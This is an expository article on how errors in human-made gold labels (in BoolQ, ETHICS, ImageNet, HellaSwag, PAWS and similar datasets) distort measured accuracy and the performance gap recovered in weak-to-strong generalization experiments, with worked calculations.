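# Human errors in the gold labels used to score weak-to-strong experiments

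## Where human-made labels enter a weak-to-strong experiment

Weak-to-strong generalization is a topic in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Developers steer language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, then reinforcing the highly rated ones in training. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, perhaps nobody can. Researchers therefore want to know what a capable system learns from a less capable supervisor.

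*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to use existing models to study how humans might supervise superhuman ones. The OpenAI team used a small model from the GPT-4 family in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman student. The large model might copy the small one's mistakes, or it might use what it learned in pretraining, its earlier training on a huge body of text, to do better than its teacher. Telling these outcomes apart requires an answer key, the gold labels, which people wrote for many of the tasks.

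A question's gold label is the answer the dataset records as correct. Its true label is the answer that is actually correct, if there is one. Burns and colleagues, like most of the field, call their gold labels "ground truth", which makes it easy to forget that gold labels and true labels can differ.

### Three training runs and one ratio

The experiment consists of three runs on the same task.

1. Researchers finetune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on the task) with gold labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on items held out from its training become the weak labels.
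2. They finetune a larger model on the weak labels alone. This is the strong student.
3. They finetune the same larger model on gold labels. This is the strong ceiling, which Burns and colleagues take to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three results, usually in test accuracy:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

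A PGR of 1 means the student did as well after training on weak labels as it would have after training on gold ones. A PGR of 0 means it did no better than its supervisor, and a student that does worse gets a negative value. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor scored 64.70%, the student 77.90% and the ceiling 93.40%. The student gained 13.20 points out of a possible 28.70, so the PGR is 0.46.

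Burns and colleagues report their main findings using this ratio. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, plain finetuning gave a median PGR of about 25% on language tasks. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the weak labels, raised the median to nearly 80%.

Gold labels affect every quantity in the formula. The weak supervisor and the ceiling model are both trained on gold labels, and the supervisor can learn systematic mistakes in them and repeat those mistakes in its weak labels. The strong student is trained only on these weak labels, so gold labels affect its training indirectly. All three models are then scored against gold labels. Each accuracy in the formula is therefore a measured accuracy (m), the share of test items on which a model agrees with the gold label. The formula does not use true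 accuracy (a), the share on which a model gives the true label.

Some of the researchers' decisions also depend on the gold labels. Burns and colleagues scored students against them many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout. In one diagnostic, they picked the point in training where agreement with the gold labels peaked, and PGR on language tasks was 15 percentage points higher than at the end of training. They call this cheating and do not offer it as a method, but the result is part of their evidence that students overfit to the supervisor's mistakes. That evidence depends on the gold labels identifying those mistakes correctly.

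### Who supplied the answers

The largest group of tasks is 22 public language datasets covering reading comprehension, science questions, sentiment, commonsense reasoning and ethics. Burns and colleagues turned them all into yes/no items with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. A multiple-choice question becomes several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer and asking whether that answer is right. They then kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each question.

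This conversion changes the label error rate (e), the share of test items whose gold label differs from the true label. Suppose a question has four options and a wrong one is marked correct. The conversion keeps two items, one with the marked option and one with an unmarked option. The first is certainly mislabeled. The second is mislabeled only if its option is the true answer, which has a one-in-three chance if the researchers draw it at random from the unmarked options. An average of 4/3 items out of two are therefore mislabeled, so if a share q of the original questions have a wrong key, e is 2q/3. An error rate published for a multiple-choice dataset therefore doesn't apply directly to the converted items.

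Most gold labels in BoolQ, one of the 22 datasets, are a single annotator's judgment. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected yes/no questions that people had typed into Google. An annotator then found a passage in a Wikipedia article that answered the question and marked the answer as yes or no. Clark and colleagues considered the quality high enough to do without a second annotator, which let them collect more data for the same money.

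Four more of the 22 come from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues commissioned from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). (Collin Burns is also an author of the weak-to-strong paper.) The worker who wrote an item usually determined its label. For the justice task, for example, workers wrote two reasonable and two unreasonable claims about what somebody deserves. Other workers then relabeled the items, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with low agreement.

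Besides the language datasets, Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles, a proprietary set of human comparisons from the training of ChatGPT, and, in a smaller experiment, photographs from ImageNet.

| Task | What the model predicts | Who or what produced the gold label |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a question and a passage | One annotator |
| SciQ | Whether a proposed answer to a science question is right | Crowd workers |
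| ETHICS: justice, deontology, virtue | Whether a claim, excuse or character trait fits | Crowd workers who wrote the item, with others relabeling it |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant | The crowd worker who wrote the pair, with others re-ranking it |
| ChatGPT reward modeling | Which of two responses a person preferred | A labeler's preference |
| ImageNet | The object category of a photograph | Crowd workers who checked images against a category name |
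| Lichess chess puzzles | The best first move | Computer analysis of the position |

Burns and colleagues credit one dataset, Twitter Sentiment, to the paper that introduced PAWS, a paraphrase dataset. This looks like a mistake, and it means readers can't trace the origin of those labels from their list. They also replaced the dataset names in their result plots with shuffled numbers, for confidentiality. So even if someone has measured the error rate of a dataset such as BoolQ, outsiders can't match it to that dataset's curve in those plots.

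In the chess task, by contrast, no annotator's opinion decides the answer. Lichess, a free chess site, makes its puzzles from games that people have played and sorts them by a chess engine's numerical evaluation of the position. In Lichess' *Puzzle Themes*, a puzzle counts as "crushing" when the advantage to be won is at least 600 centipawns, the equivalent of six pawns. Human play enters the experiment through the pretraining data, which contained games by players rated 1800 or higher, including both their good and bad moves. A student that imitated those players faithfully would lose points, whereas a student that imitated the annotators faithfully on a crowd-labeled task would gain some.

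### An answer key taken as exact

Burns and colleagues treat the gold labels as free of error. They come closest to saying so in an appendix on whether models trained only on easy items learn to handle hard ones. They rate an item's difficulty by the smallest model that consistently predicts its gold label. They then train models on items up to various difficulty cutoffs, using gold labels, which they say keeps label accuracy at 100% for every cutoff.

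If some gold labels are wrong, a capable model will tend to "miss" the items that carry them, so the procedure for rating difficulty would rate many of those items as hard. The exceptions would be items where small models learn the same mistake. The easy training sets would then have a smaller share of wrong labels than the hard ones, although Burns and colleagues designed the experiment to vary only difficulty.

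They do acknowledge other weaknesses, and list two main ways in which their setup differs from the future problem. First, future models may imitate a human supervisor's errors more easily than current students imitate a small model's, because they will have learned a great deal about how people think and write. Second, the students had probably met many of these tasks in pretraining, at least indirectly, which may make their knowledge unusually easy to draw out. Neither difference concerns the labels used for scoring.

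In another appendix, Burns and colleagues studied label errors by making several synthetic sets of weak labels, all with the same error rate. They started from the gold labels, which they treated as error-free, and flipped labels at random, on the longest items, or on the items that the ceiling model got right with most confidence. Students trained on these sets generalized very differently, and Burns and colleagues concluded that the structure of the errors matters as well as their number. The same reasoning applies to mistakes in the gold labels, but they did not extend it to those mistakes.

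Scoring models against human-made labels is defensible, because an experiment needs a fixed standard and the same one applies to all three models. If the errors in the labels were rare and random, a comparison between two training methods would probably still be valid. Researchers have to check each dataset to find out how common the errors are and whether they follow a pattern.

### Wrong, incomplete and unsettled answers

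Not every faulty item contains a mistake in the ordinary sense. Clark and colleagues checked 110 BoolQ items by labeling them afresh among three of the authors, and the recorded answers matched theirs on 90%. In five of the eleven mismatches the annotator had misunderstood the passage. Those are wrong labels: the question has a true answer, and the dataset records the other one. Clark and colleagues described the remaining six as ambiguous or debatable. A second opinion on a debatable item produces another opinion, so whether BoolQ's error rate in that sample was 10% or nearer 5% depends on what one is willing to call an error. (In a later re-annotation, *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021), the majority of annotators agreed with the original BoolQ label on 85.0% of questions.)

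ETHICS contains unsettled items by design, even though its makers excluded open moral dilemmas. Hendrycks and colleagues count a justification as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. There is, at least roughly, a fact about what such people would say, so a label can be wrong about it. But a survey of crowd workers can't settle whether the justification is actually just. Burns and colleagues blurred this difference in a side experiment, where their prompt for the justice task told the model to respond with 1 if the statement "is correct or just". Such labels support the claim that the student agrees with its labelers, but calling that agreement accuracy requires a further argument. The same is true of the preferences in the reward-modeling data.

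The remaining fault occurs when an item has several right answers but the dataset records only one. This happens even in chess puzzles with an engine-made answer key, because a position may contain more than one way to force checkmate and the puzzle file lists a single solution. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, found this while filtering weak labels on Lichess puzzles. Their filter kept some moves that the dataset marks as wrong. When they checked these moves with Stockfish, a strong chess engine, 66.1% led to a winning mate and many scored higher than the recorded move. The disputed moves were only 4.73% of the examples kept, and the filter had selected them for looking reliable, so the figures do not give an error rate for Lichess as a whole. Still, when they replaced the disputed moves with the dataset's answers, the resulting students did slightly worse at all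 four model sizes.

In the converted language tasks, an answer key that omits a second correct option produces a wrong label. These tasks ask whether a given answer is right, so the omitted option has a gold label of no when its true label is yes. Burns and colleagues note that some of their datasets have several correct answers per question, which causes no problem as long as the key lists them all.

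### The same scoring in later work

Later researchers have changed the training methods far more than the scoring. Lang and colleagues keep the three runs, the PGR formula and the gold-label tests, and use three of the original datasets (SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies PGR to settings where the test data differ from the supervisor's training data, including artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a ready-made small chat model for the weak performance, but still sets the ceiling by finetuning on what it calls "golden labels". Uzunoğlu and colleagues change the scoring most, measuring recovery from the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's, but they still test against the dataset's answers. Some of their students outscore the model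 trained on gold labels, by 44.1% to 39.9% for the largest Qwen model on chess.

On BoolQ, the ceiling model of Lang and colleagues agreed with the gold labels on 89.91% of test items. Clark and colleagues checked a sample of 110 items and found that the gold labels matched their own considered answers on 90%. A model that always gave those considered answers would therefore also score about 90%, with a sampling error of five or six points. With GPT-2 as supervisor, the plainly finetuned student's total gain on the same dataset was 0.98 points.

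## How many gold labels are wrong, and why annotators err alike

Clark and colleagues checked 110 BoolQ items by hand, but ImageNet's validation set, commonly used as a test set, has 50,000 photographs. Reviewing them at one a minute would take more than 800 hours. So most auditors have a model pick out suspicious items and ask people to review only those. The resulting error rate depends on which items the model picks and what the reviewers count as an error. For ImageNet, such choices move the estimate from about 6% to about 20%.

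### Confident learning

Confident learning is a statistical method for finding items whose labels conflict with a model's predictions. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied it in four steps to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio.

1. They get a prediction for each item from a model that never saw that item's label. For most datasets, they pretrain a model on the training set, finetune it on part of the test set and let it predict the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction.
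2. From these predictions they estimate, for every pair of classes, how many items recorded as one class really belong to the other. Adding up all the mismatched pairs gives an estimated share of wrong labels.
3. They rank the items by margin, which is the model's probability for the recorded label minus its highest probability for any other label. If the estimated share of wrong labels is 5%, they flag the 5% of items with the worst margins.
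4. Five Mechanical Turk workers review each flagged item independently. They see the recorded label and the model's preferred label, with clear examples of each, and choose the first, the second, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five choose the recorded label, the item counts as an error.

The second step assumes that the chance of a labeling mix-up depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a tiger is more likely to be labeled a cheetah than a CD player, but every photograph of a tiger has the same chance of being labeled a cheetah. The assumption is surely too simple for blurry photographs, but it does little harm here because the estimate only has to produce a list for people to check.

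Workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged items as errors across the ten datasets. The resulting error rates averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of doodles. The rate was 5.83% for ImageNet and 2.90% for the IMDB film reviews. The 3.90% rate for Amazon product reviews is an extrapolation, because the method flagged more than half a million reviews and workers checked a random 1,000 of them.

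A confirmed error in this sense need not be a clear mistake. A majority of workers preferred the model's label in 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed ImageNet errors, or 2.9% of the whole set. In 597 a majority saw both objects, in 293 a majority saw neither, and in the other 598 no answer won a majority. Clear mistakes are a smaller share of the confirmed errors in IMDB, where a majority chose the opposite sentiment in only 173 of 725. The other 552 had no majority, presumably because many reviews are mixed. Counting only clear mistakes lowers the error rate to 0.7% for IMDB and, by the same arithmetic, to about 1.6% for Amazon.

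These rates are too low in another respect. If the model also predicts the wrong label, it doesn't flag the item and nobody reviews it. Northcutt and colleagues therefore present the 3.3% as a lower bound, and for ImageNet they also measured how many errors it leaves out.

### Three figures for ImageNet

They drew one flagged and one unflagged image at random from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes (66 classes had no flagged image) and gave them to expert reviewers. The experts looked up unfamiliar classes and spent an average of 67 seconds on each label, compared with 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers. At least two experts judged each image, and they agreed on 77% and settled the rest together.

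The experts found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images, close to the workers' 42.2%, but they also found errors in 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet images are unflagged, this adds roughly 14 percentage points to the original estimate of 6%, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%. The sample of 1,000 unflagged images leaves a margin of error of about two points either way.

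Most of the added errors, 9.1 points of the 16.0%, are images that show both the recorded object and another listed one. These labels are incomplete but not wrong, as when a photograph of a hammer and a screwdriver is labeled "hammer". Another 3.7 points are images that show neither of the two objects on offer, and only 3.2 points are images where the experts preferred the other label outright.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the whole ImageNet validation set from scratch to produce ReImageNet. The team recruited and trained seven annotators, who worked through the classes in related groups. Before labeling each group, the annotators studied its images and revised its class definitions where necessary. They then drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, and could consult suggestions from several models. The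 team concluded that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and that 3.8% contain no object from any listed class.

The 12% seems to include the 3.8%. In 2,763 images, there is a single valid label and the original dataset records a different one. In 1,387, there are several valid labels and the original is not among them. Another 1,886, the 3.8%, contain nothing from the list. These add up to 6,036 images, or 12.1%. The 33.3% is largely separate, because the original label is one of the valid ones in 15,279 of the 16,666 images with several valid labels.

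The three figures differ for two reasons. The 5.83% covers only images that a model flagged, while the 20% and the 12% cover the whole set. The 20% also includes images whose recorded label is right but not the only right one, which the 12% leaves out. Removing the images that show both objects from Northcutt and colleagues' count lowers their estimate to about 11%. That is close to the result of Volkov and colleagues, though some of the closeness may be luck, since the two teams used different reviewers and class definitions.

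Of the three figures, 12% is the best estimate of the label error rate e, but it includes images that show no listed object and so have no true label for the gold label to differ from. Without them, e is about 8.6% of the remaining images. Images with more than one valid label also affect scoring, because a model that names a second valid object is marked wrong against a single gold label. Only 57% of the images have exactly one valid label and have it as their gold label.

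The share of images with several valid labels also depends on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to mark every object they could find. The annotators started marking things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognize only from context, so the team narrowed the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Earlier relabeling projects found shares between 11.0% and 21.6%. At the time of writing, Volkov and colleagues were still rechecking their labels, though they expected only minor changes.

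### Audits of text datasets

ImageNet has had far more scrutiny than any of the 22 language datasets that make up most of the evidence on weak-to-strong generalization, but there is some evidence on label errors in text. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) examined four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark in which each item asks whether one text is factually consistent with another. They had four language models label the items under four different prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities. Where the average favored a different answer from the recorded one, two of the researchers reviewed the item without seeing either label and discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

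| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summarization | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrasing | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one mislabeled example from BEGIN, the source text describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's nominee for president in 2016, and the generated text reads "She is the nominee in 2016." The dataset labels the generated text inconsistent with the source. The researchers could see no reason for this and reversed the label.

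Each rate comes from 160 items, and the last column allows for the small samples. The models disagreed with the human label on about 182 of the 640 items, and the label was wrong in about 84 of those, so the label was right slightly more often than the models. But when the models were more than 95% confident, over two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues accepted the other 458 or so labels without review because the models agreed with them, so the true error rates are probably higher than those in the table. In the PAWS sample, 10 of the 36 reviewed labels were wrong. If 5% of the remaining 124 were also wrong, the error rate would be about 10% instead of 6.2%.

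Burns and colleagues also used PAWS, so this is one of the few error rates that bear directly on their experiments, though it may not carry over exactly. PAWS labels record whether two sentences are paraphrases, while TRUE labels record whether the second is consistent with the first. A sentence that leaves out a detail can be consistent with the original without being a full paraphrase, so reviewers judging consistency could reverse a correct paraphrase label.

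HellaSwag, another of the 22, tests the ability to choose which of four endings best continues a short text. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to review all 10,042 validation items. Gemini flagged 1.1% of them for having a wrong ending marked as best, 8.0% for having more than one correct ending, and 3.2% for having an illogical ending marked as best. The prompt included the answer key, which may have biased Gemini towards accepting it, although on a subsample its judgments matched human annotators' about as well as the annotators' matched each other's.

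Other error rates for HellaSwag are much higher. Chizhov and colleagues cite a 2023 blog post by Edwin Chen, who found errors in 36% of the 300 items he examined. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) report in *BenchMarker* that every HellaSwag item breaks several rules of a 19-rule question-writing rubric from education research. Neither figure estimates e, because the recorded answer may still be right when a question has a typo or a silly wrong option. Such flaws can, however, change how hard the question is. Chizhov and colleagues classify 85.1% of the items as having utterly implausible wrong endings, and the recorded answer is correct for most of those items.

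In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched nine benchmarks for faulty questions, including OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They used only the pattern of models' right and wrong answers. If a single total score is a fair summary of ability, models with higher totals should also do better on each question. A question that strong models miss more often than weak ones is therefore suspicious, and a wrong answer key is one possible explanation. In the best case, experts found evident flaws in 84% of the flagged questions. This figure measures how accurate the flagging was, not how many questions in the whole benchmark are wrong. The flaws also include ambiguous wording and faulty grading of models' answers.

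For most of the other language datasets, there is even less evidence about label errors. Chizhov and colleagues ran automated checks on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, but these checks don't count wrong answer keys. SciQ and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, appear to have no published count of wrong labels. For SciQ, the results of Lang and colleagues give a partial limit. Their ceiling model agreed with the gold labels on 93.40% of test items, so at most 6.60% of the gold labels can be both wrong and different from the model's answer. Any other wrong labels must match the model's answers.

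Only three of the 22 datasets have a roughly measured error rate: BoolQ at 5% to 10%, PAWS at 6% or more, and HellaSwag at 1% or several times that, depending on how one treats questions with more than one good answer. The samples for BoolQ and PAWS are small. Any single error rate for the whole suite would be a guess, and 5% would be about as defensible as 2% or 10%.

### From a wrong key to a wrong yes/no label

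Weak-to-strong experiments convert multiple-choice datasets such as HellaSwag into yes/no questions, which cuts the label error rate by a third when each question has four options. The change can also be calculated for other numbers of options.

With k options, one true answer and a wrong key, the item built on the marked option is always mislabeled. The other item, built on a randomly drawn unmarked option, is mislabeled with probability 1/(k − 1). That makes an average of k/(k − 1) mislabeled items out of two, so if a share E of the keys are wrong, the label error rate after conversion is

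e = E × k / (2(k − 1))

If 10% of the keys are wrong and each question has two options, the conversion makes 10% of the labels wrong. With three options, 7.5% of the labels are wrong, with four 6.7%, and with five 6.25%. As the number of options grows, the label error rate e approaches half the key error rate E. If the researchers don't draw the wrong option at random, e can lie anywhere between E/2 and E. It would be close to E if they kept the most tempting unmarked option, because that option is often the true answer when the key is wrong.

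A key that omits a second correct answer produces fewer wrong labels. The item with the marked option is still labeled correctly, and the other item is mislabeled only if it uses the omitted answer, which again has probability 1/(k − 1). If a share D of questions have this flaw, they add D/(2(k − 1)) to the error rate.

HellaSwag has four options per question (k = 4). The wrong ending is marked as best in 1.1% of questions, which makes 0.7% of the labels wrong. Several endings are correct in 8.0% of questions, which makes another 1.3% of the labels wrong if each of these questions has just one extra correct ending, for a total of about 2%. If the questions with illogical endings have no correct option, they would add as much as 1.6 percentage points.

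These calculations assume that an option's true label stays the same when the other options are removed. That is usually true for science questions. In HellaSwag, however, the task is to pick the best of four endings, and the second-best ending may be reasonable on its own. Its gold label after conversion is no, because another ending was better, but a careful reader who sees only this ending might well say yes. The conversion could therefore create label errors in questions whose original keys were correct, and nobody seems to have measured how many.

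Burns and colleagues also balanced the classes. If more than 55% of a dataset's items had the same answer, they dropped items with that answer at random until yes and no were equal. This changes e only if one answer is wrong more often than the other. Suppose 60% of the items say no and 12% of these are wrong, while 4% of the yes items are wrong. Balancing then lowers e from 8.8% to 8.0%, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the audits.

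### Why annotators repeat each other's mistakes

Many label errors are systematic, meaning they can be predicted from the item. A few extra opinions on each item would remove most random errors, but other annotators repeat systematic ones, and models can learn them. Northcutt and colleagues concluded from the workers' reviews that most of the errors in their test sets were systematic.

ImageNet is the best-studied case. Its makers typed class names into search engines, along with synonyms and names of broader categories. Each image was given its search query as a proposed label before anyone had looked at it. Workers then saw a grid of images for one class at a time, with a description of the class, and selected those that contained an object of that class. Images with enough votes went into the dataset.

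These workers never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were. To test the effect of this, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020) took 10,000 validation images and gathered about 14 possible labels for each, mostly from the predictions of ten models. New workers then judged each label separately, as in the original procedure. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted another label at least as often as the recorded one. Some of these images contain several objects, but even when workers saw only one object, they often accepted several labels for it, sometimes as many as ten.

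When Tsipras and colleagues instead showed workers the likely labels side by side and asked them to pick one for each object, they selected far fewer labels. Much of the confusion therefore came from how the question was asked, not just from the workers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) includes an image of a feather boa labelled "quill" and one of a school bus labelled "passenger car". Either label can seem acceptable until one learns that "feather boa" and "school bus" are also on the list. Since the original workers all saw the label without the alternatives, they were all liable to make the same mistake.

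Lack of expertise has a similar effect. ImageNet contains 24 breeds of terrier, and few people can tell them all apart. Volkov and colleagues describe a snake photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper". They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake is a sidewinder, an American species that has evolved to look almost the same. Ten laypeople would probably all approve the original label, because none of them could tell the two species apart.

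Other errors come from the list of classes. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "missile" and "projectile, missile". Tsipras and colleagues found that the instructions sometimes gave workers overlapping names or Wikipedia links for such pairs. On some confusable pairs, no model they examined could tell the two classes apart much better than chance, so the recorded label may be close to arbitrary. A model can't learn to predict such labels and will lose points on them half the time.

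A model can sometimes learn to reproduce biases in how the labels were collected. Tsipras and colleagues had workers examine ImageNet pictures, and in 650 of the 2,156 where the workers saw several objects, most of them judged that the recorded label did not name the main one. Often the picture shows a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked German helmet. Most people would say that it shows a military uniform, but the label is "pickelhaube", presumably because someone had searched for that word. Models still tend to give the recorded label, which they can do because such uniforms appear often in pictures labeled "pickelhaube", while the helmet rarely appears in pictures labeled "military uniform". The label is defensible here, since the helmet is in the picture. But a model that can learn which of two valid labels an image search tends to return can also learn which wrong labels it tends to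 return.

Written definitions spread errors in much the same way. Volkov and colleagues kept a shared table of class definitions to keep their annotators consistent, but they acknowledge that an error in a definition spreads to every image of that class. They also note that all their annotators had a European background and might misread unfamiliar objects in the same way. Consistency between annotators is usually a sign of quality, but it can also result from a mistaken instruction.

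Text datasets have a version of the search-query problem. In HellaSwag, the correct ending is whatever came next in the source, either a video caption or a how-to article. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and an automatic filter kept the ones that a language model was most likely to mistake for the correct one. Each ending was therefore labelled by its origin before people reviewed whether it made sense, and they had to catch any machine-written ending that happened to fit. Going by the figures of Chizhov and colleagues, the reviewers quite often missed such endings.

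An answer's wording also gives clues to its origin. Chizhov and colleagues gave models the HellaSwag endings without the text they were supposed to continue. Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still chose the recorded ending 64.6% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. On PIQA, which has two options per question, it scored 77.1% without the question and 86.4% with it. On Winogrande, whose options are single words, the same test gave 49.8%, no better than chance. Length is one clue, as a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, was right on 72% of HellaSwag questions when the recorded ending was the longest of the four and on 59% of the others.

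Chizhov and colleagues argue that memorization is not the main explanation for the HellaSwag results, partly because removing the text left many of the models' wrong answers unchanged as well. If they are right, a model can predict many gold labels from style alone. Most of those labels are correct, so this is not in itself evidence of label errors. But when two endings are equally good, a model may still match the key by recognizing which ending a person wrote. The same could happen in any dataset where the right answers are written in a different style from the wrong ones.

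### What a majority vote leaves in place

Many dataset makers try to control quality by having several annotators label each item and keeping the majority answer. How well this works depends almost entirely on whether the annotators' mistakes are independent.

If each annotator is wrong on 20% of yes/no items, independently of the others, the majority of five annotators is wrong when three, four or five of them err. The probabilities are 5.12%, 0.64% and 0.03%, which add up to 5.8%. The total falls to 1.2% with 11 annotators and 0.1% with 21, and it approaches zero as more are added.

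Now suppose that 5% of the items are misleading, and that nine in ten annotators get them wrong. The other 95% are as before. On the misleading items, five annotators produce a wrong majority 99.1% of the time, and adding more annotators raises that rate.

| Annotators per item | Wrong majority if all errors are independent | Wrong majority if nine in ten err on 5% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 23.5% |
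| 5 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

With one annotator per item, the two cases look alike. With 21, nearly all the errors in the last column are systematic, and adding more annotators will not bring the rate below 5%. Voting also makes these errors harder to spot. Five annotators all agree on 59% of the misleading items, because they tend to make the same mistake, but on only 33% of the ordinary ones. If a dataset maker keeps only the unanimous items, the misleading ones rise from 5% of the pool to 8.7% of what remains. The filter removes nearly all the random errors, so the overall error rate still falls, from 10.5% to 8.7%, but almost all the remaining errors are systematic.

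Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ETHICS by discarding items on which relabelers agreed poorly. This was sensible, since low agreement often indicates a careless label or an unclear scenario, but it couldn't have removed a scenario that most of the workers misread in the same way. Most BoolQ items had only one annotator, so the dataset presumably has more random errors than one with five annotators per item, and adding annotators would presumably remove a larger share of its errors.

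The nine-in-ten figure is invented for the example, and real items surely vary, with some misleading nearly everyone and others only a slight majority. ImageNet confirms that wrong labels can survive a majority vote. Its makers required a "convincing majority" of workers to agree, yet Volkov and colleagues count about 12% of the labels as wrong. Volkov and colleagues also conclude from earlier work on crowdsourcing that voting reduces random errors but not systematic bias. They cite a finding that, on fine-grained categories such as species, one expert label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

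Beyer and colleagues measured how well a majority vote worked. They had five computer vision experts label 256 images, then compared these labels with those of crowd workers. Five workers judged each image, considering up to eight candidate labels at once. The experts accepted 90.8% of the labels that a majority of workers accepted, but the majority found only 71.8% of the labels that the experts gave. Beyer and colleagues got better results with Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which weights each worker's votes by their estimated reliability. But the basic form of this method estimates reliability largely from how well workers agree with one another, so when most of them share a mistake, it will give the dissenter a low reliability estimate.

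People who review labels for errors can also err alike. On the same set of flagged ImageNet images, Northcutt and colleagues' workers chose the model's suggested correction for 24.7%, compared with 17.7% for the experts. The experts more often said that neither label fit (10.6% against 6.4%). The reviewing page offered two labels, and workers who rejected the first seem to have been too ready to accept the second. Northcutt and colleagues also report rare cases in which all five workers agreed on a wrong correction.

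## How wrong labels change measured accuracy and the recovered gap

When a yes/no item has a wrong gold label, a model loses the point if it gives the true answer and gains it if it repeats the labeler's mistake. The effect on a score therefore depends on how many labels are wrong and how often the model is wrong on the same items. Northcutt and colleagues note that most research on label errors concerns training data, and that errors in test sets have different consequences. These consequences are fairly easy to calculate for yes/no items, which make up all the converted language tasks in weak-to-strong experiments.

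### The yes/no formula

Suppose a test set has label error rate e and a model has true accuracy a on it. The model and the gold label are both wrong on a share j of the items. The gold label alone is wrong on e − j of the items, and the model alone is wrong on 1 − a − j. Both are right on the remaining share, a − e + j.

The model scores a point when it agrees with the gold label, which happens when both are right or both are wrong. (With only two possible answers, two wrong answers are always the same.) Measured accuracy is therefore

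m = (a − e + j) + j = a − e + 2j

The shared error rate j can't exceed e or 1 − a. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) showed for email that j can change the measured error rate a lot within those limits. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% can have a measured error rate anywhere from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a filter with a true error rate of 1%, the range is 5.0% to 7.0%, so the worse filter may appear better.

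The rest of the calculations use a hypothetical example in which 8% of the gold labels are wrong and the true accuracies are 0.70 for the weak supervisor, 0.82 for the strong student and 0.88 for the ceiling. The student gains 12 of a possible 18 points, so the true PGR is 0.67.

### Independent errors leave PGR unchanged

Suppose a model is wrong equally often on correctly labeled and mislabeled items. Its errors are then independent of the label errors, and j = e(1 − a). Putting this into the formula gives

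m = a(1 − 2e) + e

The e at the end is the same for every model, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. What remains is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. Both differences in PGR shrink by this factor, and it cancels:

measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(student − supervisor) / [(1 − 2e)(ceiling − supervisor)] = true PGR

In the example, the measured accuracies are 0.668, 0.769 and 0.819. The student's gain falls from 12 points to 10.1 and the full gap from 18 to 15.1, but PGR is still 0.67. This holds even when researchers don't know e, which is useful because few of the 22 language datasets have a measured error rate.

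Wrong labels make PGR less precise. A wrong label marks every right answer to that item wrong and every wrong answer right. Any difference between two models on the item changes sign but keeps its size, so the random variation in the differences stays about the same while the gaps shrink. The sampling error of PGR therefore grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2e), which is a 19% increase in the example. With 1,000 test items and three models whose errors are independent, the standard error rises from about 0.08 to about 0.10. Restoring the original precision would take about 42% more items.

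*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) studies the same trade-off for a single classifier. Assuming a known label error rate and independent errors, it derives how many noisy test items are needed to replace one perfectly labeled item, and describes the number as surprisingly low for realistic error rates. In the running example, estimating the ceiling's true accuracy takes about twice as many noisy items as clean ones.

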